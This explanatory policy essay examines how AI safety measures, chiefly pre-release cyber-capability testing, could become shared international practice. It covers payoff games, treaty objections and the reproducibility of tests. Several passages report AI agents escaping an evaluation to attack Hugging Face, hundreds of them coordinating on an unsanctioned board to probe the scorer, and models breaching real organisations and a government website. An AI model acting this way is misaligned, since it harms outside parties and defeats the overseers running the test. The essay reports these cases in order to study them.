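# Bringing technical AI safety measures into international practice: the steps and the obstacles

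## From a research result to a practice that states share

AI safety research produces methods for making artificial intelligence less likely to cause harm, such as tests that look for dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, monitors that watch the model after release, and devices that would record how much computation a data centre performs. A method becomes a *safety proposal* when someone puts it forward as something states should require or use. It becomes *multilateral practice* when several states agree to do it in the same way and then do so. Two governments that happen to run similar tests do not have a multilateral practice, because they have not agreed to it. Nor do thirty governments that sign a statement in favour of testing but then test in different ways or not at all.

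Few proposals have become practices that states share. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023. It also lists government initiatives, from the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to a 2024 Council of Europe convention. A common criticism in the literature is that many of these initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles and leave AI with less oversight than other high-risk industries.

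### Frontier models and evaluations

Most of the proposals concern *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The same general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer chemistry questions. Which models count as frontier changes as models improve, so lawmakers tend to use a measurable threshold, usually the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at $10^{25}$ FLOP. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the first threshold ranges from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, although the people proposing them broadly agree with each other.

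An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Two kinds are common for hacking. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In a cyber range, the model has to work its way through a simulated network from first entry to final target. Ranges are more realistic than single tasks but still easier than real attacks because, as AISI notes, they have no defenders fighting back and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

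AISI's hardest cybersecurity range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help, the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed it.

A score also depends on the tester. *Elicitation* is the work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do, and a tester who puts little effort into it will underestimate the model. AISI found that just raising the usual cap on how much computation a model may use during a test changes the model's measured ability.

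### Why governments pay attention now

In June 2026, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that the newest models were about to boost offensive hacking (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, 2026). Within weeks, some of the tests went wrong.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using tools) escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR interpreted the attack as mainly an attempt to work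 out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Government testers had a similar failure. While AISI was comparing an old range with a new one over 122 runs with seven models, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. In September, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This last case is a clear argument for joint action, because the developer was in one country and the files belonged to the government of another.

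### Five levels of agreement

A proposal can settle at any of five levels.

1. A *shared finding* is a statement about the world that several governments accept as a basis for discussion. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, with contributors from 33 countries, is the main example. It obliges nobody to do anything.
2. A *shared method* is a common way of measuring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government testing bodies founded in November 2024, met in Seoul in 2026 to continue outlining best practice for evaluations. Members may use it or ignore it.
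3. A *technical standard* is a document of agreed requirements or methods from a recognised standards body, voluntary unless a law relies on it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, tells an organisation how to manage its AI. It contains no test of hacking ability.
4. A *political commitment* is a public promise by states without legal force. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct in 2023 under which developers are to test advanced systems before and after release.
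5. A *verified obligation* binds states in law and lets others check that they comply. None exists for frontier models.

Two instruments come near the fifth level. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is legally binding, but on broad principles of human rights and democracy, and it sends no inspector to look at a model. The EU's AI Act has detailed duties and an authority that can enforce them against companies. It works because the member states had already handed lawmaking powers to common institutions, which is not something the United States or China has done or is likely to do. (The White House Accord of September 2026 belongs on none of the levels. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, signed by the president and the leaders of six technology companies, so only one state took part.)

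Proposals do not always go through these levels in order, though the numbering suggests they do. The Hiroshima code included a commitment to testing before anyone had agreed how to test. Under a commitment like that, every signatory can claim compliance and nobody can show otherwise. If states share a method but have not committed to using it, the measuring may be excellent, but it stops as soon as one government changes its mind.

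### Four groups with different clocks

The work of moving a proposal between levels falls to four groups.

| Group | Produces | Accepts as evidence | Decides by | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Papers, datasets, code | Data and arguments that others can check or repeat | No joint decision; peer review, then replication or neglect | Weeks for a preprint, up to a year or more for a reviewed paper |
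| AI safety institutes | Test results, advice to their own government | Their own tests, on models that developers let them use | Managers and ministers | Days to weeks per model, months for a new test |
| Standards bodies | Requirements and test methods | Expert agreement that a requirement is workable and that two auditors would reach the same verdict | Consensus among national delegations, then a ballot | About three years at ISO |
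| Diplomats | Declarations, treaties | Reports that their capitals have endorsed | Usually consensus, so one firm objection can block a text | Months for a declaration, years for a treaty |

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its current official name. The British institute, AISI, dates from 2023 and by its own count had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. That is fast for a government but slow compared with the models' progress, since the length of cyber task they can complete alone has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, a standard that takes three years to write spans nine doublings, and the models it finally applies to can handle tasks about 500 times longer than models could when drafting began. That figure is rough, because the trend could change and AISI calls such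 measures inexact predictors of performance. But even a tenth of that growth would make a standard that names particular tasks obsolete by the time it took effect.

Secrecy causes a separate problem. The United States has a voluntary scheme for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models, but the standards behind the tests are classified (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). There are decent reasons for this, because a published test of hacking skill is also a training aid. But researchers cannot replicate a classified result, standards bodies cannot cite it, and foreign diplomats have to take it on trust.

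### One research sentence in three forms

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. For $n$ pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If about a quarter of the 95 tasks are expert-level (a guess, for illustration), then $n$ is 24 and the standard error is roughly nine points. A researcher would then report that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert tasks, with a standard error of nine points. The 71.4% is the estimated chance that the model solves another task of the same kind.

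A standards writer cannot use this sentence as it stands, because an auditor needs a yes or a no. Suppose the draft requires extra safeguards for any model that solves a hypothetical 70% of the tasks. If the auditor looks only at the central figure, the safeguards apply to GPT-5.5 but not to Mythos Preview, although the test cannot tell the two apart. If the whole range of one standard error must lie above 70%, they apply to neither model. If the range only has to touch 70%, they apply to both. The choice between these rules determines whether the developer or the public bears the risk from the uncertainty, and statistics cannot settle that choice. The draft must also fix the task set, the number of attempts, the computing budget and whether the tester switches off the model's refusals, because each of these affects the score.

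Even a perfectly accurate test result has to be interpreted. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Officials emphasised different things about the Zero Energy result. AISI said its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, looking at the same runs, said they did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The two statements are compatible, but delegates could quote the first to argue for acting and the second to argue for waiting.

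By the time the diplomat has finished, the sentence may read, "States should, as appropriate, assess advanced AI models for serious cyber risks." The number is gone, "serious" is undefined, and "as appropriate" lets each government decide what is appropriate. The wording is meant to be acceptable to every delegation, but American negotiators may object to the term "AI" before anyone discusses the substance. Since 29 September 2026, an executive order has directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence and policy documents, as Arnold & Porter explain.

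Vagueness of this sort makes it easier to get states to sign, but it may make cooperation harder later. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate catastrophe. When the players do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among people who want the cooperative outcome and understand the stakes. Each player holds back because they doubt that the others will pay. The experiments tested laboratory players rather than governments, but this mechanism does not obviously depend on who is playing.

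### The running example: cyber tests before release

One proposal is concrete enough to follow from research result to shared practice. Before a developer releases a frontier model, a qualified tester would measure its offensive cyber capability (its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers), and other governments would receive the result.

Parts of this already happen in the United States. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up the classified benchmark and invited developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. The order states that its testing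 provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention other governments.

Britain tests too, with access that developers grant voluntarily, and in July AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, a request that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. About two weeks later Washington reportedly dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a Telegraph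 report and had no confirmation from the administration or the companies. AISI's testing of American models therefore depended on a permission that the US government could withdraw and restore within a month, even though the two countries are close allies and AISI is the best-funded government testing body in the world.

To become multilateral practice, the proposal needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

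1. What does each state give up by testing and sharing, and which results can rivals exchange without handing each other a guide to attack?
2. Would testers in two countries, working separately on the same model, get the same score?
3. Whose account of what the score means will governments accept, when some of the evidence is secret?
4. Which countries should begin, and in which forum?
5. Who writes the test down as a standard, and can they finish before the models outgrow it?
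6. What exactly does a state promise? "Before release" is harder than it looks: the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a test at the point of release would have come too late.
7. How would another state find out that a developer had skipped the test, or made a model look weaker than it is?
8. What does a country with no frontier developer get from the arrangement, and what say does it have in the rules?

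## What the proposal costs each state, and what rivals can share

If a state joins an agreement on testing, its developers may have to wait before selling a model, and its officials may have to tell foreigners things they would rather keep secret. Whether the agreement lasts depends largely on what each government would gain by breaking it. A government would gain nothing by breaking some parts of the cyber-testing proposal, but quite a lot by breaking others.

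### Agreements that hold by themselves

In this example, two states, A and B, both test frontier models for hacking ability and want to read each other's reports. A already uses one report format and B another. A state gains 4 if it can read the other's reports and loses 1 if it changes format, in arbitrary units. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
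|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's format | −1, −1 | 3, 4 |

Once both use A's format, neither wants to leave it. If B went back to its own format, it would save the cost of changing but could no longer exchange reports, so its payoff would drop from 3 to 0. The same holds if both settle on B's format. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and an agreement of this kind needs no inspectors or penalties.

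The states can still fail to agree. Each prefers its own format by one point, and if both hold out, they stay at 0. A respected third party can end the deadlock by picking a format, because a state that doesn't get its preferred format still gains 3 points by accepting the other one.

### Agreements that each side gains by breaking

Now suppose each state has a model that did alarmingly well on a cyber test. Each must decide whether to delay its release for some months while software companies fix the weaknesses that such models find. If either state delays, both avoid harm worth 3, since attackers can reach across borders. The state that delays alone bears the loss of 4 in sales and competitive position.

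| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A releases | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by releasing and 2 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 0 by releasing and −1 by delaying. Releasing is better for A by one point either way. The same is true for B, so both release and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had delayed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to both AI companies and countries, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing commercially and strategically.

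Checks can change these payoffs. Say that inspectors catch a broken promise with probability $q$, and that a state they catch loses $F$, for instance through lost access to its partners' markets. Releasing while the other side delays now brings $3 - qF$ instead of 3, so keeping the promise pays when

$$qF > 1.$$

With a penalty of 4, inspectors need to catch more than one breach in four. The condition is the same if A expects B to cheat, because A then compares −1 for complying with $0 - qF$ for cheating. A strong enough check therefore deters a state from cheating out of fear that its rival will cheat, as well as from cheating to gain an advantage.

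Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest state with probability $f$, the condition becomes $(q - f)F > 1$. With $q = 0.5$ and $f = 0.3$, the penalty has to exceed 5. At a penalty of 5, an honest state expects to lose 1.5 points through false accusations, which leaves it 0.5 of the 2 points that made the agreement worth signing. Unreliable tests of a model's abilities can therefore make states less willing to sign.

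States can also punish a breach themselves, by refusing to cooperate the next time. Each new generation of models is another round. Let $\delta$ be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to this one. If a single breach ends cooperation for good, breaking the promise brings 3 once and keeping it brings 2 every round, or $2/(1-\delta)$ in total. The promise therefore holds when $\delta \geq 1/3$, which is not a demanding condition. But $\delta$ has to be at least 0.76 if a breach goes unnoticed for four rounds. It has to be at least 0.8 if a breach is noticed at once but brings a lead worth 10 instead of 3. A developer might expect a lead that large if its models were about to speed up its own research.

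One form of compensation is an advance agreement that a state that releases pays an amount $t$ to one that delays. If $t$ is above 1, delaying is the better choice whatever the other state does, so neither has to pay. This works only if both believe the payment would be made, so it amounts to a penalty for releasing.

When the costs are unequal, compensation can persuade a state to sign where checks alone cannot. If the delay costs A, the home of the leading developers, 7 instead of 4, A ends up at −1 when both states delay, below the 0 it gets with no agreement. Even perfect inspection would not persuade A to sign. But B still gains 2, so it could offer A something worth between 1 and 2 and leave both better off, with checks to hold each side to the bargain. If the delay costs A 10, A ends up at −4, B's gain is too small to make up for the loss, and no agreement to delay can benefit both.

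### Which kind the cyber test is

The running example contains both problems. The report format, the definitions and the number of attempts a model gets are coordination problems. Exchanging results is harder, because each government would like to receive other governments' findings and withhold its own. When Washington asked American companies in September to hold back new models from Britain's AISI, there was no agreement to break, and Britain had no penalty to apply.

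The cost of testing a model before release depends on how long the release has to wait. If a test takes a few days, costs a state 1 and brings it a benefit of 3, a government that counts only its own benefit will test regardless of what its rivals do. Governments may also accept longer waits on their own. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI could not offer GPT-5.6 to everyone at once and limited access by tier, because officials judged it about as capable as the restricted Anthropic models. These cases show that the US government will sometimes impose a delay without waiting for other states. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a delay as part of a bargain, because export controls are meant to deny a technology to foreigners.

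The dilemma is sharper when a bad result has consequences for everyone. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pause certain research and development, and that other developers then pause too during an investigation. They found the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look very much like a cartel.

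The cyber test is thus mostly a coordination game until a model turns out to be dangerous, when it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government could agree to the testing in good faith and still prefer to release a model that tests as dangerous.

### What rivals could work on together

Joint work carries risks even when nobody has to delay anything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of safety work against four such risks. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It could help a rival in particular to catch up. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. Or it could give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides use.

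| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

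Verification methods are ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computation a training run used. They suit cooperation between rivals because the two sides can agree beforehand which claims to check, which limits what each learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The risks come mainly from developing the methods. Building a check into chips may require each side to know the other's hardware in detail, and a rival that helps build the check could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

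Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules about whom to notify. They get the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly contain what all sides already know. States and companies have sometimes bent standard-setting to their own advantage, but that harm is different and milder. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster that states buy for safety research can train dangerous models just as well.

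Sharing evaluation methods can reveal elicitation techniques, which are ways to get better performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival that learns how testers get the best hacking performance out of a model also learns how to improve its own model's hacking. A numerical score can also help a developer who wants a dangerous capability by giving it a target.

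These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on argument and not measurement, and they cover risks but not benefits. Protocols rate well partly because the accompanying advice is to avoid sensitive subjects, and a protocol with no national-security content is safe almost by definition. But a protocol for cyber tests detailed enough to give two countries the same score would have to specify the tasks and the elicitation, and it would then carry the same risks as joint evaluations.

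This suggests that, in the running example, rivals could exchange the report format, the definitions, the rules for isolating a test and general-purpose testing software such as AISI's Inspect, which Bucknall and colleagues think unlikely to reveal sensitive information. They would withhold the tasks, the prompts and any record of a successful attack. Overall scores fall in between because they are easy to send, but a government that cannot see how a rival produced a score has little reason to believe it. Secure environments that let one party run tests without revealing its test data might help, and early trials suggest that they are possible.

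### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has shared a safety technology with its main rival before. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating without authorisation. They say this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

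Neither payoff table describes this case. The United States was safer if no Soviet officer could fire a weapon on his own, whatever the Soviet Union did in return, so it needed no promise from Moscow and no inspector. If the Soviets had ignored the designs, the Americans would have lost very little.

The United States did not share the locks with Pakistan, however. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the Bush administration had debated doing so after the attacks of September 2001 but had decided that legal restrictions ruled it out. It supplied helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment instead. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology inside their warheads might contain a secret switch for turning the weapons off.

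The American motive was much the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from what was offered. One side can explain the principle of a lock to the other in conversation, but a working lock has to fit a particular warhead. The supplier may therefore learn about the warhead, and the owner has to trust the supplier. The Pakistani suspicion is the same fear of backdoors that arises with jointly built verification tools.

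The nearest equivalent in AI may be advice on keeping a test contained. Agents that escape from a badly isolated cyber range in any country can attack anyone on the internet, as happened to Hugging Face in July, so each government has a selfish reason to explain good isolation to its rivals. It could describe the defences without detailing how agents broke through them. Some other safety methods, unlike a lock on a bomb, also make the technology more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model both safer and more capable. A state that shares such a method gives its rival a better product.

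### Whether better design can help at all

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the incidents of 2026, Anton Leicht argues that treaty designers are working on the wrong problem. National interests block agreement, he says, and a cleverer mechanism would not change them. The United States builds most frontier models and could regulate them at home, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It might want other things from them, such as manufacturing, military bases and intelligence. He expects a Chinese initiative to fail because any state that joined would risk losing access to American chips and models. He also thinks smaller powers have no leverage, and that the leading AI powers would see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

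Leicht adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips, it put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers. He expected hard bargaining over this but saw almost none. Governments' beliefs also change faster than negotiations move. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation on a minor subject, and when AI became politically important, ministers reopened compromises their officials had already reached.

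He therefore expects narrow agreements made in a hurry after something has gone wrong. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race continued for four years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

In the terms of the payoff tables, Leicht places the United States among the states that lose 7 or 10 from delay, for which inspection alone achieves nothing. With a loss of 7, a bargain is still possible if others offer something unrelated to AI in return, and he expects Washington to prefer that sort of bilateral deal. With a loss of 10, only a change in how the government sees the danger would help.

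The events of 2026 support him in part. Cyber attacks were on his list of possible triggers, and the United States responded to the new hacking abilities mainly at home, with a voluntary testing scheme in June and a voluntary accord in September, while rejecting global rules. His claim that the United States needs little from other countries looks weaker now, because a delay that applies only to American companies does not cover Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reports that these models are closing the gap with American ones and pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one government.

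Leicht also separates interests from mechanisms more sharply than his own evidence allows. He lists the exposure of confidential model weights and training methods among the reasons great powers avoid inspection. An inspection that revealed less would give them less reason to refuse, so the choice of mechanism affects a government's interests. The Soviet Union got the designs for nuclear locks partly because the Americans could explain them without exposing anything else. Leicht replies that researchers have made verification technically possible but not trustworthy to suspicious governments, and Pakistan's fear of a secret switch suggests that he is partly right. Better design can therefore help, but only if the suspicious government can check the design for itself.

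McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published by Lawfare, that an agreement could do harm. They write that the United States leads in AI and would keep its promises, while authoritarian rivals would cheat and use the time to catch up with or even overtake it. Nuclear treaties could be monitored because they had a clear goal and concerned materials that were scarce or hard to move. To monitor AI, states would need deep access to one another's models, data and code, and McBride and Thierer think it highly unlikely that any would grant it. They add that even people within one country cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" means.

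The first part of this argument describes the cell of the table in which A delays, B releases and A gets −1. It is a sound objection to a treaty without checks, but it does not show that every treaty leads there, because the outcome depends on $q$ and $F$. McBride and Thierer accept that monitoring can work for nuclear weapons, so they would have to show that no inspection of AI can be good enough. Their strongest evidence is the access problem, and how far inspectors can get around it is still an open technical question. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that points the other way, at least in part, because the chips for training frontier models come from a concentrated supply chain and outsiders can detect and measure computation. McBride and Thierer expect the cost of training to fall, which would shrink this advantage for inspectors.

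The disagreement about values matters less for cyber tests than for most AI rules, because two governments with opposite views of free speech can still agree on whether a model broke into a simulated network. McBride and Thierer also wrote at a time when they could treat AI-driven cyberattacks as one of several exaggerated fears. Few officials would call that fear exaggerated after the summer of 2026.

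Treaty drafters have tried to answer both objections by changing the payoffs. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether states comply with common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This restriction is the penalty $F$, and its size depends on who joins. Exclusion would be very expensive if the United States and China both joined, but if neither did, they would lose little by staying out. Other proposals offer compensation, such as a share in AI resources for states without leading developers. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. They cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims but have done better when they concerned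 trade or finance and included enforcement.

That finding partly supports each side of the dispute. Scholefield and colleagues come close to Leicht on timing, since they concede that people may respond only after concrete harm has occurred. They still want states to build testing and incident reporting now, while Leicht wants short, modular proposals ready for a crisis meeting. A common report format for cyber tests would satisfy both.

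The developers' own statements are newer evidence about costs. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The number of signatures soon passed 1,200. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

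The AI company staff who signed the statement would bear much of the cost of a delay. Axios reports that they think competitive pressure keeps any single lab from slowing down alone, and they are asking for the tools to slow down together. This is some evidence that American developers are interested in an agreement, but it is weak, because the statement binds nobody and a company that intended to race would lose nothing by letting its staff sign. The government's interests also differ from the companies'. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so many Americans who have never worked for a developer would lose money in a slowdown.

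There is a stronger case for building the tools early than for trusting the signatories. If automated research makes a lead much more valuable, states will be more tempted to break an agreement, as happened above when the gain rose from 3 to 10. They would then need checks most, but would find it harder to agree on them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A company that accepts embedded evaluators gives up some secrecy but need not lose much time, so it can accept them even if a rival refuses. The other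 two steps concern the pace itself, and a company that slowed down alone would be in the same position as A when A delays and B releases.

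## Getting the same test result in different countries

Suppose two governments promise to hold back any model that scores above a certain mark on a cyber test. If their testers get different scores for the same model, one government may accuse the other of cheating even though both are honest. Government institutes have run joint tests since 2024 to learn what causes such differences, and found them even on school arithmetic problems.

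### Three institutes and one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network then called itself, ran its first joint test in October and November 2024. Teams in the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a standard way of scoring the answers. They wanted to learn what happens when several teams run the same test, and knew that the benchmarks were probably too easy to show much about the model.

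The GSM8K benchmark consists of word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore lowest at 89.9%.

The teams swapped code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to answer parsing and token limits. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number, which a small program, the parser, extracts and compares with the right one. If the parser accepts only "18" and the model writes "18 dollars", a correct answer can count as wrong. A token limit caps the length of the answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it cuts the model off mid-reasoning, there is no final number to extract. After the teams fixed their code,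 Singapore got 96.2%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so with the same model, the fixes changed Singapore's score by about 83 answers.

Part of the gap between Britain and the United States may be real too. The two countries reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which look like standard errors. If so, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.6 points only about one time in 25.

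The teams chose their own prompts for SQuAD 2.0. This reading comprehension benchmark includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The score, called F1, combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gave.

| Institute | SQuAD 2.0 score | How the team prompted the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
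| Singapore | 77.5 | Four examples, no reasoning, basic instructions |
| Britain | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, no reasoning, basic instructions |

The institutes put these gaps down to prompting. The American team had simply spent more time on its prompts.

With a hypothetical pass mark of 80, Llama passes in the United States and fails in Britain and Singapore. In a cyber test, a higher score means more risk, so the same scores would lead to extra safeguards only in the United States. A developer who could choose its tester would then pick the one who tries least hard.

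The margins in the table give no warning of this. They cover only the luck of which questions happen to be in the test, while the three scores themselves have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The uncertainty in a single institute's score, counting both sources, is about

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 4.7^2} \approx 4.7 \text{ points.}$$

Ten times as many questions would cut the 0.4 to about 0.13 but leave the total unchanged. Three institutes are too few to estimate the spread between them well, but the published margins would matter more than that spread only if the estimate were more than ten times too large.

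### What an agreement has to fix

To get comparable scores, states would have to agree on at least these five things:

- *Model version.* Testers need the same weights, and they also need the same hosting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is the Network's guidance of July 2026, warns that companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the weights at lower precision.
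- *Prompts.* The agreement has to say whether every tester uses the same wording and the same examples.
- *Elicitation.* If testers may write their own prompts and give the model tools, the agreement has to say how much effort and computation they must put in.
- *Scoring.* This includes the parser, the number of attempts and what counts as success.
- *Access.* A tester who can switch off the model's refusals or read its reasoning learns more than one who can only send it questions. Deeper access also creates more chances to tamper with the model or steal its weights, which gives developers a reason to limit it.

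Chemical laboratories check for a similar problem with ring trials, in which each laboratory measures a portion of the same sample and they compare results. The joint tests work in much the same way, but confirming that two hosting companies are serving the same model is harder than dividing a water sample into identical portions.

Better record-keeping cannot settle how testers should prompt a model or otherwise elicit its abilities. Using the same prompt everywhere makes scores easy to compare, but a prompt that suits one developer's model may suit another's badly, and attackers will use whatever works. The Network says that scoring should always be the same, but that the elicitation method should depend on what testers want to know. For a dangerous ability, that is usually the model's best performance.

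On this view the SQuAD scores do not contradict each other. The model scored 82.7 with careful prompting in the American test and 73.3 with basic prompting in the British one. States could therefore agree to count the highest score any qualified tester obtains, which would remove the incentive to choose a lazy tester.

Using the highest of several scores would also bias the result upwards, because the highest score is often the luckiest. If three equally good testers use different tasks and each has a standard error of nine points, the highest of their scores will overshoot the truth by about eight points on average. A tester who keeps adjusting the prompt may also end up with one that works only on the tasks used to adjust it. To prevent this, the Network's guidance recommends dividing the tasks into three parts: two to five for a first look, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and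 20–30% that testers leave untouched until the final run.

That division leaves few tasks for the final run when a benchmark is small. Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, would have 8 to 12 in the final run, so a single task would move the score by 8 to 12 percentage points. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more, but small benchmarks would still need people to write more tasks.

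### Other languages and automated judges

Only the American team ran the third benchmark of 2024, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave it worked examples in English for every language, which may explain part of the difference.

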